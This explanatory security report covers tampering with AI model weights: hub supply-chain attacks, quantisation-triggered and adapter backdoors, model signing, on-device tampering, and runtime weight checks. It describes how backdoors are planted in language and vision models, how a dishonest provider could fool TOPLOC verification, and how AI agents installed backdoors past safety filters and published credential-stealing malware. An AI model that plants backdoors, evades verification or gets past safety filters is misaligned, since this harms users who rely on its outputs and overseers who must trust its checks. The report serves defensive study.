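### Having the provider commit to its calculations

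Auditors can learn more if the provider cooperates. In TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues developed at the AI company Prime Intellect, the provider keeps a compact record of the model's internal calculations as the model writes each answer. A verifier with the same weights can later repeat the calculations and compare the results with the record.

The record comes from the model's last layer, which produces thousands of numbers for each token. In their main tests, Ong and colleagues kept the 128 largest and their positions, once for every 32 new tokens. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, so they stay almost the same on different hardware. TOPLOC encodes the 128 values and their positions in the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, storing all the last layer's numbers for 32 tokens would take about 262 kilobytes.

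To check an answer, the verifier runs the prompt and the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time. The verifier then compares the largest values with the record and accepts small differences. Ong and colleagues set the tolerances by testing different GPUs, software versions and ways of dividing the model among GPUs. In their experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

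Cryptographic proofs could provide a stronger guarantee, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one existing system would need about 23 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

TOPLOC has an important advantage against backdoors because the provider makes a record for every answer, including those where the trigger appears. If the verifier checks one of those, it should find that the altered weights produced different internal values, even without knowing the trigger. A customer could also ask for a check on any answer that looked wrong. On ordinary answers, however, the effect of a change as small as one flipped bit might well fall within the tolerances.

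A dishonest provider could get around this check, however, because the verifier only repeats the genuine model's calculations on the finished text, and the provider can do the same. It could write the answer with an altered model, run the genuine model over the text once, and submit the resulting record. The extra run would reduce the savings of a provider trying to cut costs, but it would hardly matter to an attacker who wants to control the answer. To close this gap, the verifier would also have to check that the genuine model was likely to have written the text, for example with a score like that of Mei and colleagues, though a single false but plausible statement could still pass.

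The verifier also needs the weights, which most customers of closed models don't have. A developer that licenses a closed model to hosting companies has the weights and could check those hosts' answers. Customers without the weights would need another method, such as attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is running. Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust defence against substitution, but only the provider can enable it.

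## Checkpoints altered before they are loaded

An inference provider may unknowingly serve an altered model if someone changed the checkpoint before it reached the server. Each step between the developer and the server needs a different check.

| Step | Who could change or replace the weights | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer's staff, or an intruder using their accounts | Comparison with the copy saved after training |
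| Hub account | Whoever controls the account, or registers its name after the owner deletes it | The developer's signature, or a request for one exact version |
| Mirror | The mirror's operator, or an intruder there | A digest obtained directly from the developer |
| Conversion or quantisation | Whoever converts the file, or a publisher who planned for the conversion | Tests of the converted model |
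| Provider's storage | Administrators, deployment software, or an intruder | A signed list of digests, checked before each load |
| Loading | Any software package running in the same process as the model | Checks of the weights in memory |

Sharif points out in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, protects a file in transit but not after it arrives. TLS also doesn't protect against changes made to a checkpoint before the download began.

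### Hostile code and altered numbers

A hostile repository can run malware on the computer that downloads it, or it can supply a model with altered weights. The malicious campaigns that researchers reported on hubs in 2026 used malware. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and listed more than 200,000 downloads. A script in the repository fetched data-stealing malware on Windows machines.

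In November, the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The hostile code ran before the computer read any weights, and one of the models had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

Software that loads models can refuse to run a repository's code unless the user agrees, but this safeguard has failed too. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in a Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

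Using safetensors files instead of pickle files removes one source of this danger, because the loading program only copies numbers and never runs code from the file. The program can check that each block of weights fits inside the file, but not that the numbers are correct. The format also doesn't protect against other files in the repository, such as a malicious script.

GGUF files, which are popular with people who run models on their own computers, usually contain a chat template as well as weights. The template arranges the user's words into the format the model was trained on. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file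 that the software running the model does not read. The attacker later changed the template so that the model's replies began with a command to unpack and run the trojan.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) dates that change to 26 November, so anyone who examined the model's answers before then would have seen nothing wrong. The attacker made these models misbehave without editing their weights, so comparing the weights alone would have missed the change, but a digest of the whole file would have exposed it. A scan for hidden programs and hostile templates would pass a file in which only the weights had changed.

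### Look-alike and abandoned accounts

In the best-known demonstration of altered weights on a model hub, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" from the group's name. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%.

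That small difference shows that the edit did little general damage. It is weaker evidence about whether testing could have found the false fact, because ToxiGen doesn't cover the Moon landing. Huynh and Hardouin also worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for tracing where models come from. According to the AI Incident Database, people downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh thought that those people knew about the backdoor and that the model had probably never reached a real product.

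By late 2026, AI agents could make more ambitious changes. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 install backdoors in five models that interpret images. The models had between 0.9 and 4.3 billion weights, and the trigger was a pattern too faint for people to notice. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content. When the trigger was present, the altered versions of these three approved 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected. Their accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points.

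The agents changed less than 0.03% of each model's weights, for under $30 per model. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the runs. The result suggests that skill is no longer much of a barrier to tampering with small models like these, but it doesn't show that an agent could do the same to a frontier model.

An attacker who has an altered model still has to get people to use it. The attacker can trick careless users with a misspelled name, and even careful users by taking over an abandoned one. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a new model under the old address.

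If the original owner deletes the account, downloads fail until someone recreates the model, and the failures may alert users. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops working and users receive the stranger's model without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names among the models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered customers. They registered one name for each service and uploaded a model containing code under each. When the services deployed these models, the code gave the researchers access to the environments running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could register. They did not test altered weights, but a model with altered weights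 could have reached users by the same route without running any code.

Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model rather than the latest. A stranger who recreates the missing owner's account can't easily reproduce that version, so the download should fail rather than deliver a different model. They also advise organisations with sensitive systems to check a model and then keep their own copy.

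The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face raised the possibility of an intruder altering models while keeping their rightful names, although the company found no sign of this in its public models. Pinning a version might not help if the intruder controls the hub, because the hub also supplies the version records. The user would need a digest or signature from a source other than the hub.

### Models that change when quantised

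Many users run a quantised copy of a model instead of the checkpoint that the developer published, and someone else may have made that copy. An attacker can publish a checkpoint that behaves well in full precision but badly after an honest person quantises it.

This is possible because quantisation discards information. A simple method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s:

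quantised weight = s × round(w/s)

Quantisation rounds weights, so with a step of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Across billions of weights, an enormous number of different full-precision models quantise to the same model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that these full-precision models need not behave alike. A model that behaves well before quantisation may therefore behave badly afterwards.

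Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, demonstrated the problem for GGUF, using three language models and nine of its quantised formats. The quantised versions misbehaved more often than the full-precision ones, by 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content chosen by the attacker, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Quantising to GGUF takes a fair amount of computing, so volunteers often do it and share the results. The volunteer in this attack is honest, so a user who checked only the volunteer's reputation would not detect the tampering.

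Dardini and colleagues tried a military example, in which two translation models swapped words for friend and enemy when translating from English to Ukrainian. They tested each model on 1,000 artificial radio messages. The last column gives BLEU, the standard score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

| Model | Version | Friend-or-enemy terms reversed | BLEU |
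|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 16-bit | 0% | 22.9 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 8-bit | 56.0% | 17.3 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 4-bit | 82.3% | 17.2 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 16-bit | 0% | 33.4 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 8-bit | 83.3% | 27.1 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 4-bit | 85.0% | 31.3 |

A strict comparison of translation quality might have caught most of these models, since three of the four quantised versions lost more than five points. Dardini and colleagues also warn that artificial messages may make the swap easier to learn than real ones would.

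The attack works better when the attacker knows the quantisation method in advance. In a further test, Dardini and colleagues prepared both models for 8-bit quantisation, then quantised them with three 4-bit methods instead. M2M100 reversed 86% of the terms at 8 bits but less than 7% with any of the 4-bit methods. NLLB still reversed 46% with one of them and about 5% with the other two. Choosing an unexpected method may therefore disrupt an attack, but an operator can't count on it, especially against an insider who knows the method in advance.

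Quantisation also gave mixed results against the image backdoors of Dabholkar and colleagues. Some survived, and quantising removed others but left the model giving wrong or malformed answers to ordinary inputs, which would at least alert the operator to a problem.

The most dependable check is to test the quantised model itself and compare its answers with those of the full-precision version. An inference engine that quantises during loading leaves no separate file to test, so the operator has to test the running model. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a repair that also uses the full-precision model as a reference, on the grounds that this model still behaves benignly. The repair is meant to work even if the defender doesn't know whether there is an attack.

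An attack can also come through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an operator adds to a base model to specialise it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that uses only a malicious adapter. The attacker doesn't change the base model or the quantisation method, and doesn't need to know which method the victim will use. The base model's digest would still match, so the operator has to verify and test the adapter too.

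### Replacing the whole checkpoint

Someone who can write to the provider's storage can carry out the model swap that Banerjee and Aarne warn about. Checking file names and sizes won't reveal the swap, because a retrained copy has the same number of weights as the original.

An outsider can sometimes replace a model while its owner is uploading it. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) reports a flaw that made this possible in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. The software could place a model in temporary storage without checking who owned that storage. An attacker who owned it had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service read it, and needed no access to the victim's account.

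Hadad's replacement model ran code when it loaded, but an attacker could also have used the flaw to deliver altered weights. Google completed its fix in April 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers saw no attacks using the flaw. The owner could have detected the swap by computing a digest before uploading the model and checking it at loading, but a digest computed after the upload would have matched the attacker's model.

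### Compromised packages in the serving process

Even if a checkpoint is clean, software on the server can alter the weights once they are loaded. An inference engine relies on many software packages, which run in the same process and can write to the GPU memory that holds the weights. The operator can't simply block writes to that memory, because the engine needs them to load the weights.

In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious package to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory, which changed its answer to a question about the Moon landing. The checkpoint on disk stayed the same. They used a small laboratory model and did the work at Stealthium, which sells security monitoring for GPUs and so has a commercial interest in the threat. The basic claim is still credible, since training software routinely changes weights in GPU memory.

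Attackers have already compromised packages that AI developers use. Stojaczyk and Tinoco list three cases: torchtriton in 2022, LiteLLM in March 2026 and lightning in April 2026. They do not describe any of the three as changing a model's weights. The two attacks in 2026 stole credentials, perhaps partly because credentials are easier to sell than a subtly altered model. An attacker with other aims could presumably have used the same access to rewrite weights.

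Operators can reduce this risk by installing few packages, pinning their versions and checking their digests. They would have to check the weights in memory to find a change that a package has already made.

### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a digest of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different digest. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as the first.

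A digest is only useful if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't change. If the developer posts it beside the checkpoint on a hub, an intruder who takes over the account can replace both. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of linked keys. The developer signs the checkpoint with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

Suppose a checkpoint consists of ten files. The developer's software computes a digest for each file. It then lists the digests and file paths in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The developer signs the manifest and publishes it with the model. A user's software recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If an attacker changes one weight, the digest of that file no longer matches the manifest. The attacker can update the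 manifest to hide the change, but then the signature won't match, and the attacker can't make a new one without the developer's private key.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. With the tool described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user specifies both the identity that should have signed the model and the login service that confirms that identity. Without this step, a signature offers little protection against impostors, because the fake EleuterAI account could have validly signed PoisonGPT under its own name.

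### Adoption of model signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops shared security tools, has tried to make signatures work the same way for all models. In April, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, released a signing tool that accepts models of any format or size. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, introduced a common specification for these signatures. The contributors came from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer.

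The clearest case of adoption is NVIDIA, which has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. That does not cover models from other developers. Google said in April 2025 that it planned to build the tool into the upload process of model hubs. There appears to be no public figure for how many hub models are signed or how many users verify the signatures.

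The signing tool may still look unfinished to cautious companies. The package page for its October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), labels it "alpha", meaning an early test version. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face. The purchase could help signing spread, since NVIDIA already signs its own models.

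Conversion complicates signing because each converted copy needs a new signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out three levels of signing. At the first, a signature protects the model's files. At the second, a chain of signatures lets a user trace a converted model back to its source. At the third, signed records also let an organisation apply its own rules automatically, for example by rejecting any model without an approved origin.

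A chain of signatures would help expose a converter who secretly swapped in another model, but only if someone repeated the conversion and compared the results. It would not reveal the attacks by Egashira and Dardini and their colleagues, because in those the original publisher is the attacker and the converter is honest.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone with a particular key or account signed them. It doesn't show that the model was sound when they signed it. A model that was trained on poisoned data, or that an insider altered before signing, will pass every later check of its signature. An intruder who steals the signing key or takes over the signing account can also produce valid signatures until the owner notices and revokes the key or account.

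Knowing how the developer trained the model would help, but outsiders can rarely confirm it. Huynh and Hardouin point out that even a fully open training process is hard to repeat exactly, because GPUs and software introduce small random differences. Retraining the model would be expensive and would produce different weights. Sharif adds that the common formats for recording a model's lineage have no cryptographic check, so users have to take the record on trust.

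Inspecting the weights can sometimes reveal a problem that a signature check can't. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to their altered models, but no clean copy for comparison and no ability to run them. The agent identified every altered model and raised no false alarms on the clean ones, partly by finding unusually large weights in a few layers when the neighbouring layers looked normal. But the experiment covered only a handful of small models, and the agents that installed the backdoors were not told to hide them from an auditor.

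## Models on phones, vehicles and other devices

When a company ships a model in a phone or a car, someone else holds the hardware, often for years. The company can no longer decide who touches the machine, as it could in a data centre, and can protect the weights only through the device's own software and chips.

A hostile app or remote intruder may try to change the weights from inside the device, but starts without permission to write to other software's files. A thief, repairer or household member may have physical access to the device. Both kinds of attacker target the person who relies on the model. The owner may also want to get around the maker's restrictions, perhaps to remove a filter or run a different model.

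### How apps store their models

Developers usually pack a model into an app as an ordinary file. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American stores and found that 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the 2020 team could extract 66% of the models that did have protection. If that rate holds across apps, an attacker could have obtained the models from about 80% of the apps that used machine learning.

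In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 that contained models in TFLite, a common format for phones. These apps held 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers counted models instead of apps, so their figures don't prove that protection has got worse since 2020. They also searched for recognisable file names, so they would have missed models that developers had hidden well.

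An attacker who can read a model still needs a way to change it on someone else's phone. The operating system stops one app from writing to another's private files, so a hostile app would normally need to exploit a flaw in the system. Some apps make tampering easier by keeping models in shared storage or downloading them over a connection that an attacker can intercept. Otherwise, an attacker can try to get the victim to install an altered copy of the whole app.

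### Altered models in repackaged apps

Repackaging means taking an app apart, changing something and putting it back together. Android requires a signature on every app but accepts one from any developer, so an attacker can sign the altered copy with their own key. The phone won't install that copy as an update to the genuine app, because the keys differ, so the victim has to install it separately.

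*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) automated this attack by adding a small trigger detector to each model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) changed only the weights and left the model's structure unchanged. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also rewrote weights, but to add a watermark that would let a developer recognise a stolen model. The watermark works like a backdoor, since the model gives a chosen answer when the input contains a secret pattern.

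| Study | Apps collected | Apps with models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Hua and colleagues | 43,507 | 116 | 54 apps still worked with a backdoored model |
| Wei and colleagues | 38,387 | 66 | 11 models backdoored, with 96.4% average success |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | 63,121 | 403 | 327 apps still worked and responded to the secret pattern |

Among the apps altered with DeepPayload, a traffic-sign app read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a no-stopping sign. A face-login app mistook a person holding the trigger for someone else, and a cash reader for blind people read a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. Antivirus programs look mainly at code, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many of these programs, flagged none of the altered apps. It also flagged none of the apps in *MalModel* (2025), which hid ordinary malware inside a model's weights.

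The 11 models that Wei and colleagues backdoored included ones for recognising pneumonia, retinal disease and banknotes. Their average accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.22% to 91.15%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the same method lowered the accuracy of two small models designed for phones by about 7 and 9 percentage points. A backdoor may therefore be easier to hide in a model with a narrow task.

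Some apps check their own signature and refuse to run if it has changed. This check caused 34 of DeepPayload's 62 failures, and most of the others came from limits in the researchers' tool. It was the only effective protection they found, but it works only against repackaging and wouldn't stop an attacker who replaced the model in storage or memory after the genuine app had started.

### Models built into the phone

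Many models come with the operating system, which is better protected than an app. In secure boot, a small program fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next piece of software before starting it. Each piece then checks the next, up to the operating system. Apple's devices also keep the system on a sealed, read-only volume and verify it at start-up.

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model files from Apple's systems. They could read the weights in 368 of them and recognised no encryption in any. These models' jobs include sorting text messages, predicting battery use and ranking suggestions.

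The team tested tampering on a virtual iPhone that it had jailbroken, meaning it had removed the maker's restrictions on what software can do. The team changed four weights, or 16 bytes, in a model that helps choose suggestions. For seven of eight test inputs, the model's answer changed from grouping events to showing the most recent one, and the eighth became a tie. The team called the model directly and did not observe the phone's own services acting on the altered answers.

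The phone accepted the edit because, as far as the team could find, nothing checks individual model files once the system is running. The seal is the main barrier, and how well it works depends on what the attacker controls:

| Attacker's control | Models on the sealed volume |
|---|---|
| Root access on an ordinary phone | Can read them but not change them |
| Root access on a jailbroken phone | Can change them until the next restart |
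| Control of the start-up process | Could make changes that survive a restart |

The team confirmed that a restart restored the original answers, but it inferred the last row from the lack of other checks.

Apple also delivers some models as separate downloads, which the phone stores outside the sealed volume. An intruder with root access can write there, so these models may be easier targets, though the team reported no attempt to alter one. Three of the built-in models are designed for retraining on the device. Retraining would change a model's digest, so comparing it with the digest of the file Apple shipped couldn't distinguish personalisation from tampering.

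Agyemang and colleagues recommend checking each file's digest when the phone loads it, which would have caught all their edits with little overhead. They did not report the missing check to Apple because an attacker needs root access to exploit it. That reason is fair for most users but weak for those who have jailbroken their phones for other purposes.

### Language models and adapters

Language models are often too large to pack into an app. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of adding one to a mobile game, describes model files of 1.6 to 3.9 gigabytes. When an app downloads such a file separately, the app's signature does not cover it, so the developer has to add a check of the model's own signature or digest.

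There is far less evidence about tampering with language models on phones than with image classifiers. *SoK*, a survey of AI security on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes the security of these language models as largely unexplored. The success rates from repackaged image apps may not apply to them.

Adapters are an obvious route for attackers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) says that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of them and that users often load one after only a quick test. It also shows that poisoned training data can reliably give an adapter a backdoor.

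Phones usually run quantised models, so a test at full precision may miss a backdoor that takes effect only after quantisation. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, malicious adapters passed full-precision tests but changed the target decisions under all five quantisation methods tried.

*From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) considers a robot whose language model turns instructions into movement commands. The company assembling the robot unknowingly installs a malicious adapter, and the robot works normally until an instruction contains the trigger phrase. The attacker needs no access to the finished robot. Under the paper's assumptions, the attacker doesn't control the instructions either, so the trigger has to be something a user will eventually say.

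### Faults caused with laboratory equipment

Someone with physical access to a device can disturb its chip while it runs. *DeepLaser* (2018) ranks the usual methods by precision. The most basic is to briefly change the chip's voltage or clock signal, which can disrupt a sequence of instructions. Electromagnetic pulses can target a particular area, including memory. Lasers are the most precise and can flip single bits.

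Early research on neural networks mostly simulated such faults. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) points out that simulation left it unclear whether real equipment could produce them. Researchers have since demonstrated some of these faults on small chips. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) reviews this work and also describes backdoors triggered by a physical fault rather than by something in the input.

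| Equipment | Access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Direct access to an 8-bit microcontroller | Skipped instructions caused wrong classifications, using 5 to 15 faults |
| Laser | Direct access to a 32-bit microcontroller | Changes to several weights during loading caused wrong classifications |
| Clock or voltage disturbance | Physical access, without invading the chip | Disrupted the model's calculations |

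These microcontrollers are far simpler than the processor in a phone or a self-driving car, and the attack on the 8-bit chip worked less well on larger networks. Skipping an instruction also leaves the weights unchanged. These results give little reason to think that a laser is a practical way to install a precise backdoor in a large model.

A person with that much access will usually have easier options, such as replacing the stored model on a device without secure boot. Fault injection may matter more for bypassing protections. *DeepLaser* mentions attacks that skip the PIN check on a smartcard, and the same kind of fault could presumably bypass a signature check.

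### Encrypted files and protected execution

An app can store its model encrypted and decrypt it just before use, which hides the weights from someone who only copies the file. But the device has to hold both the key and the decrypted model at some point, and anyone with enough control over the device can capture the model then. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) makes this point about SafetyCore, an Android component that detects sensitive images, although the researchers could recover its model from storage without capturing it during use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues extracted about 90% of the encrypted models in their sample.

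Encryption alone is also the wrong tool against tampering, because it is meant to keep the model secret. The tool MMGuard adds an integrity check by linking a model to its app and verifying the model's digest at start-up. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that it worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up. But the check runs inside the app, so an attacker who repackages the app may be able to remove it.

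A protected execution area, which the hardware isolates from the device's main operating system, is harder to bypass. Arm's version for phones is TrustZone. *FlexServe* (2026) explains that this isolation matters because the core of a phone's operating system contains a great deal of code and therefore many bugs. *TZ-LLM* (2025) runs a whole language model inside TrustZone. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that this delays the first word of an answer by 5% to 28% and slows the rest by 1% to 5%.

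That overhead looks acceptable for sensitive uses, but few apps can use such a system yet. Phones have different chips, model formats and AI software, and a protected area has to support each combination. It also has to verify the model before loading it, or it will protect the model even if it has been altered.

Research has concentrated on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defences and about a quarter of the attacks concerned theft of intellectual property. Huang, Zheng and colleagues sort defences into obfuscation, authorisation, protected execution and watermarking. They list only authorisation, which includes MMGuard, as a defence against changed weights. Protected execution could help too, but its designers have mostly tried to keep weights secret.

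### When the owner wants the change

A device's owner has the right to install software on it and can practise tampering on a second device. Secure boot and protected execution can still obstruct the owner, because the maker controls the keys.

*AttestLLM* (2025) proposes a way for a manufacturer to ensure that its hardware runs only approved language models. The manufacturer hides a watermark in the weights, and software in the protected area checks it layer by layer. A hypervisor then ensures that the model running outside the protected area is the one that passed. The paper's reasons include protecting the manufacturer's intellectual property and avoiding damage to its reputation from devices that behave unsafely.

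Whether the maker should be able to stop owners from changing a model depends on who bears the risk. An owner who changes the message filter on their own phone mainly affects themselves, but altering a car's driving model may endanger other people, which gives the maker and regulators a stronger reason to prevent it. Locking owners out can also stop them from repairing or inspecting a model they depend on.

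### One device or every device

An attacker who alters the model on one phone affects the people who use that phone. To affect a million phones, they would need access to each of them, unless they could put the altered model in an official update. The apps that DeepPayload altered included a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. The researchers' copy could harm only people who installed it, but the same change in a genuine update could reach most of the app's users.

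Makers defend against this route by signing updates. The device checks the signature before installing an update, and should also refuse an old version with known flaws, even if its signature is valid. These checks stop an attacker who intercepts the download but, as with signed checkpoints, they don't stop one who tampers with the update before it is signed or steals the signing key.

The Hacker News reports that in June 2026 the security company Kaspersky discovered malware that had spread through the built-in updaters of Android-based head units, the computers behind car dashboard screens. The attackers wanted to commit advertising fraud and route internet traffic through the cars, and the report does not mention any change to an AI model. Attackers with similar access could presumably install altered weights on any unit that ran a model. A driving model might be harder to reach, since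 it may run on a separate computer with its own update checks.

A change sent to every device is more likely to be discovered than one sent to a few, because any researcher who buys the device can examine the model file. An attacker with access to the update system might therefore send the altered model only to chosen victims, whose phones few people would ever inspect. Finding different models on two phones wouldn't prove tampering, since Apple, for example, has a system for giving different devices different versions of a model. An investigator would need the manufacturer's record of which version each phone should have.

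## Checking the weights while the model runs

A signature check at load time covers only the file on disk. It can't detect later changes to the copy in GPU memory that the engine is using. A compromised package, an intruder with root access or a bit flip could make such changes. To find them, the operator has to examine the memory itself or something that depends on its contents.

### Hashing the weights in memory

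The most direct check is to compute a digest of the weights in GPU memory and compare it with an earlier one. This finds any changed bit, including one that installs a backdoor, even if the operator doesn't know the backdoor's trigger.

Getting the right reference digest is difficult. Engines often quantise the weights and split them among GPUs during loading, so the digest of the developer's file usually won't match. The operator can record a digest for each GPU just after loading a verified checkpoint, but later checks against those digests will miss any change made before they were recorded. Repeating the conversion on a separate, trusted machine avoids this problem if the conversion produces identical bits each time.

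The cost depends mainly on the size of the model. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. If the operator splits it over two GPUs that can each read 3.35 terabytes per second, one full pass takes at least

140 GB ÷ (2 × 3,350 GB/s) = 0.021 seconds

Reading the 140 gigabytes of weights takes 21 milliseconds. Hashing them adds to this and could take longer than the reading. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the GPUs already read them all each time they generate one, so a check requires about as much reading as one extra token. Reading the weights once a minute would take up 0.035% of the GPUs' time, and once a second would take up 2.1%.

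Hashing on the server's main processor would be much slower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that one processor core could encrypt and authenticate about 14 gigabytes per second. At that rate, 140 gigabytes would take about ten seconds.

Researchers have tried to save time by checking less, and *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reviews several of these methods. RADAR stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights. The checksum has only four possible values, so some changes will leave it the same. HashTag hashes only the layers most vulnerable to bit flips. This makes sense against an attacker who can flip just a few bits, but one with write access could alter the other layers instead.

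### How often to check

If the operator checks every ten minutes, a lasting change can affect answers for up to ten minutes, and five on average. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that fairly long intervals are safe against Rowhammer, because GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. GPUThor has since weakened this argument, because it can lead to a complete takeover of a card in about a minute when ECC is off. An attacker who already has permission to write to the weights can change them immediately.

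That attacker could also restore the original weights before the next check. If the checks happen at fixed times, the attacker can avoid every one of them. Suppose instead that the operator checks at a random moment in each ten-minute period. A change that lasts two minutes then has about a 20% chance of being present during a check. If the attacker makes such a change on ten separate occasions, the chance that at least one check catches it is

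1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Random checks are therefore good at exposing a long campaign but poor at preventing one wrong decision at a known time. For an important decision, the operator could hash the weights just before and just after the model answers, and withhold the answer until the second check passes. A delay of a fraction of a second would often be acceptable.

### Reloading from a trusted copy

Reloading the weights removes a change whether or not anyone has detected it. Yuan and colleagues give a reload time of 160 seconds for models of around 70 billion weights. At that speed, reloading once a day takes a copy of the model out of service for 0.2% of the time, and reloading every hour takes it out of service for 4.4%. An operator with several copies can reload them one at a time so that users notice nothing.

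The operator should hash the weights before reloading them, because otherwise the reload destroys the evidence of any tampering. The new copy has to come from a source the attacker can't change. If the attacker can still get into the server, they can alter the weights again.

### Test inputs with known outputs

LM-Fix, a defence by Tahmasivand and colleagues, tests the model's behaviour instead of reading its weights. It gives the model a fixed input, has it generate one token, and compares the numbers from the last layer with stored values. It treats any difference as a fault. LM-Fix can run this test after the model writes each answer but before the user receives it.

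Researchers tested LM-Fix by flipping random single bits in ten versions of language models with 1 to 30 billion weights, 500,000 times for each version. With a test input of 200 tokens, LM-Fix caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and slowed the models by 1.0% to 7.7%. The paper's abstract reports a detection rate of more than 94%, but five of the ten versions fell below that in this test. With 1,000 tokens, LM-Fix caught between 96.8% and 99.9% of the flips, but the slowdown reached 28.9% for the smallest model.

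Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. LM-Fix also caught every attack in a trial of two methods that remove a model's refusals by flipping between 5 and 25 bits.

LM-Fix can repair small changes to the weights without fully reloading the model. It compares each layer's output with stored values to find the affected rows and columns of weights, then solves equations to recover the original weights. This can restore up to 50 weights per layer and is more than 100 times faster than reloading, but the stored data increases the model's memory use by 1.9% to 5%. The repair would be most useful on a device with a slow connection, but it could not undo a model swap.

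The comparison has to be exact, and GPUs can give slightly different results when the software or workload changes. An operator can probably keep conditions constant for the test, but may need to record new values after every software update.

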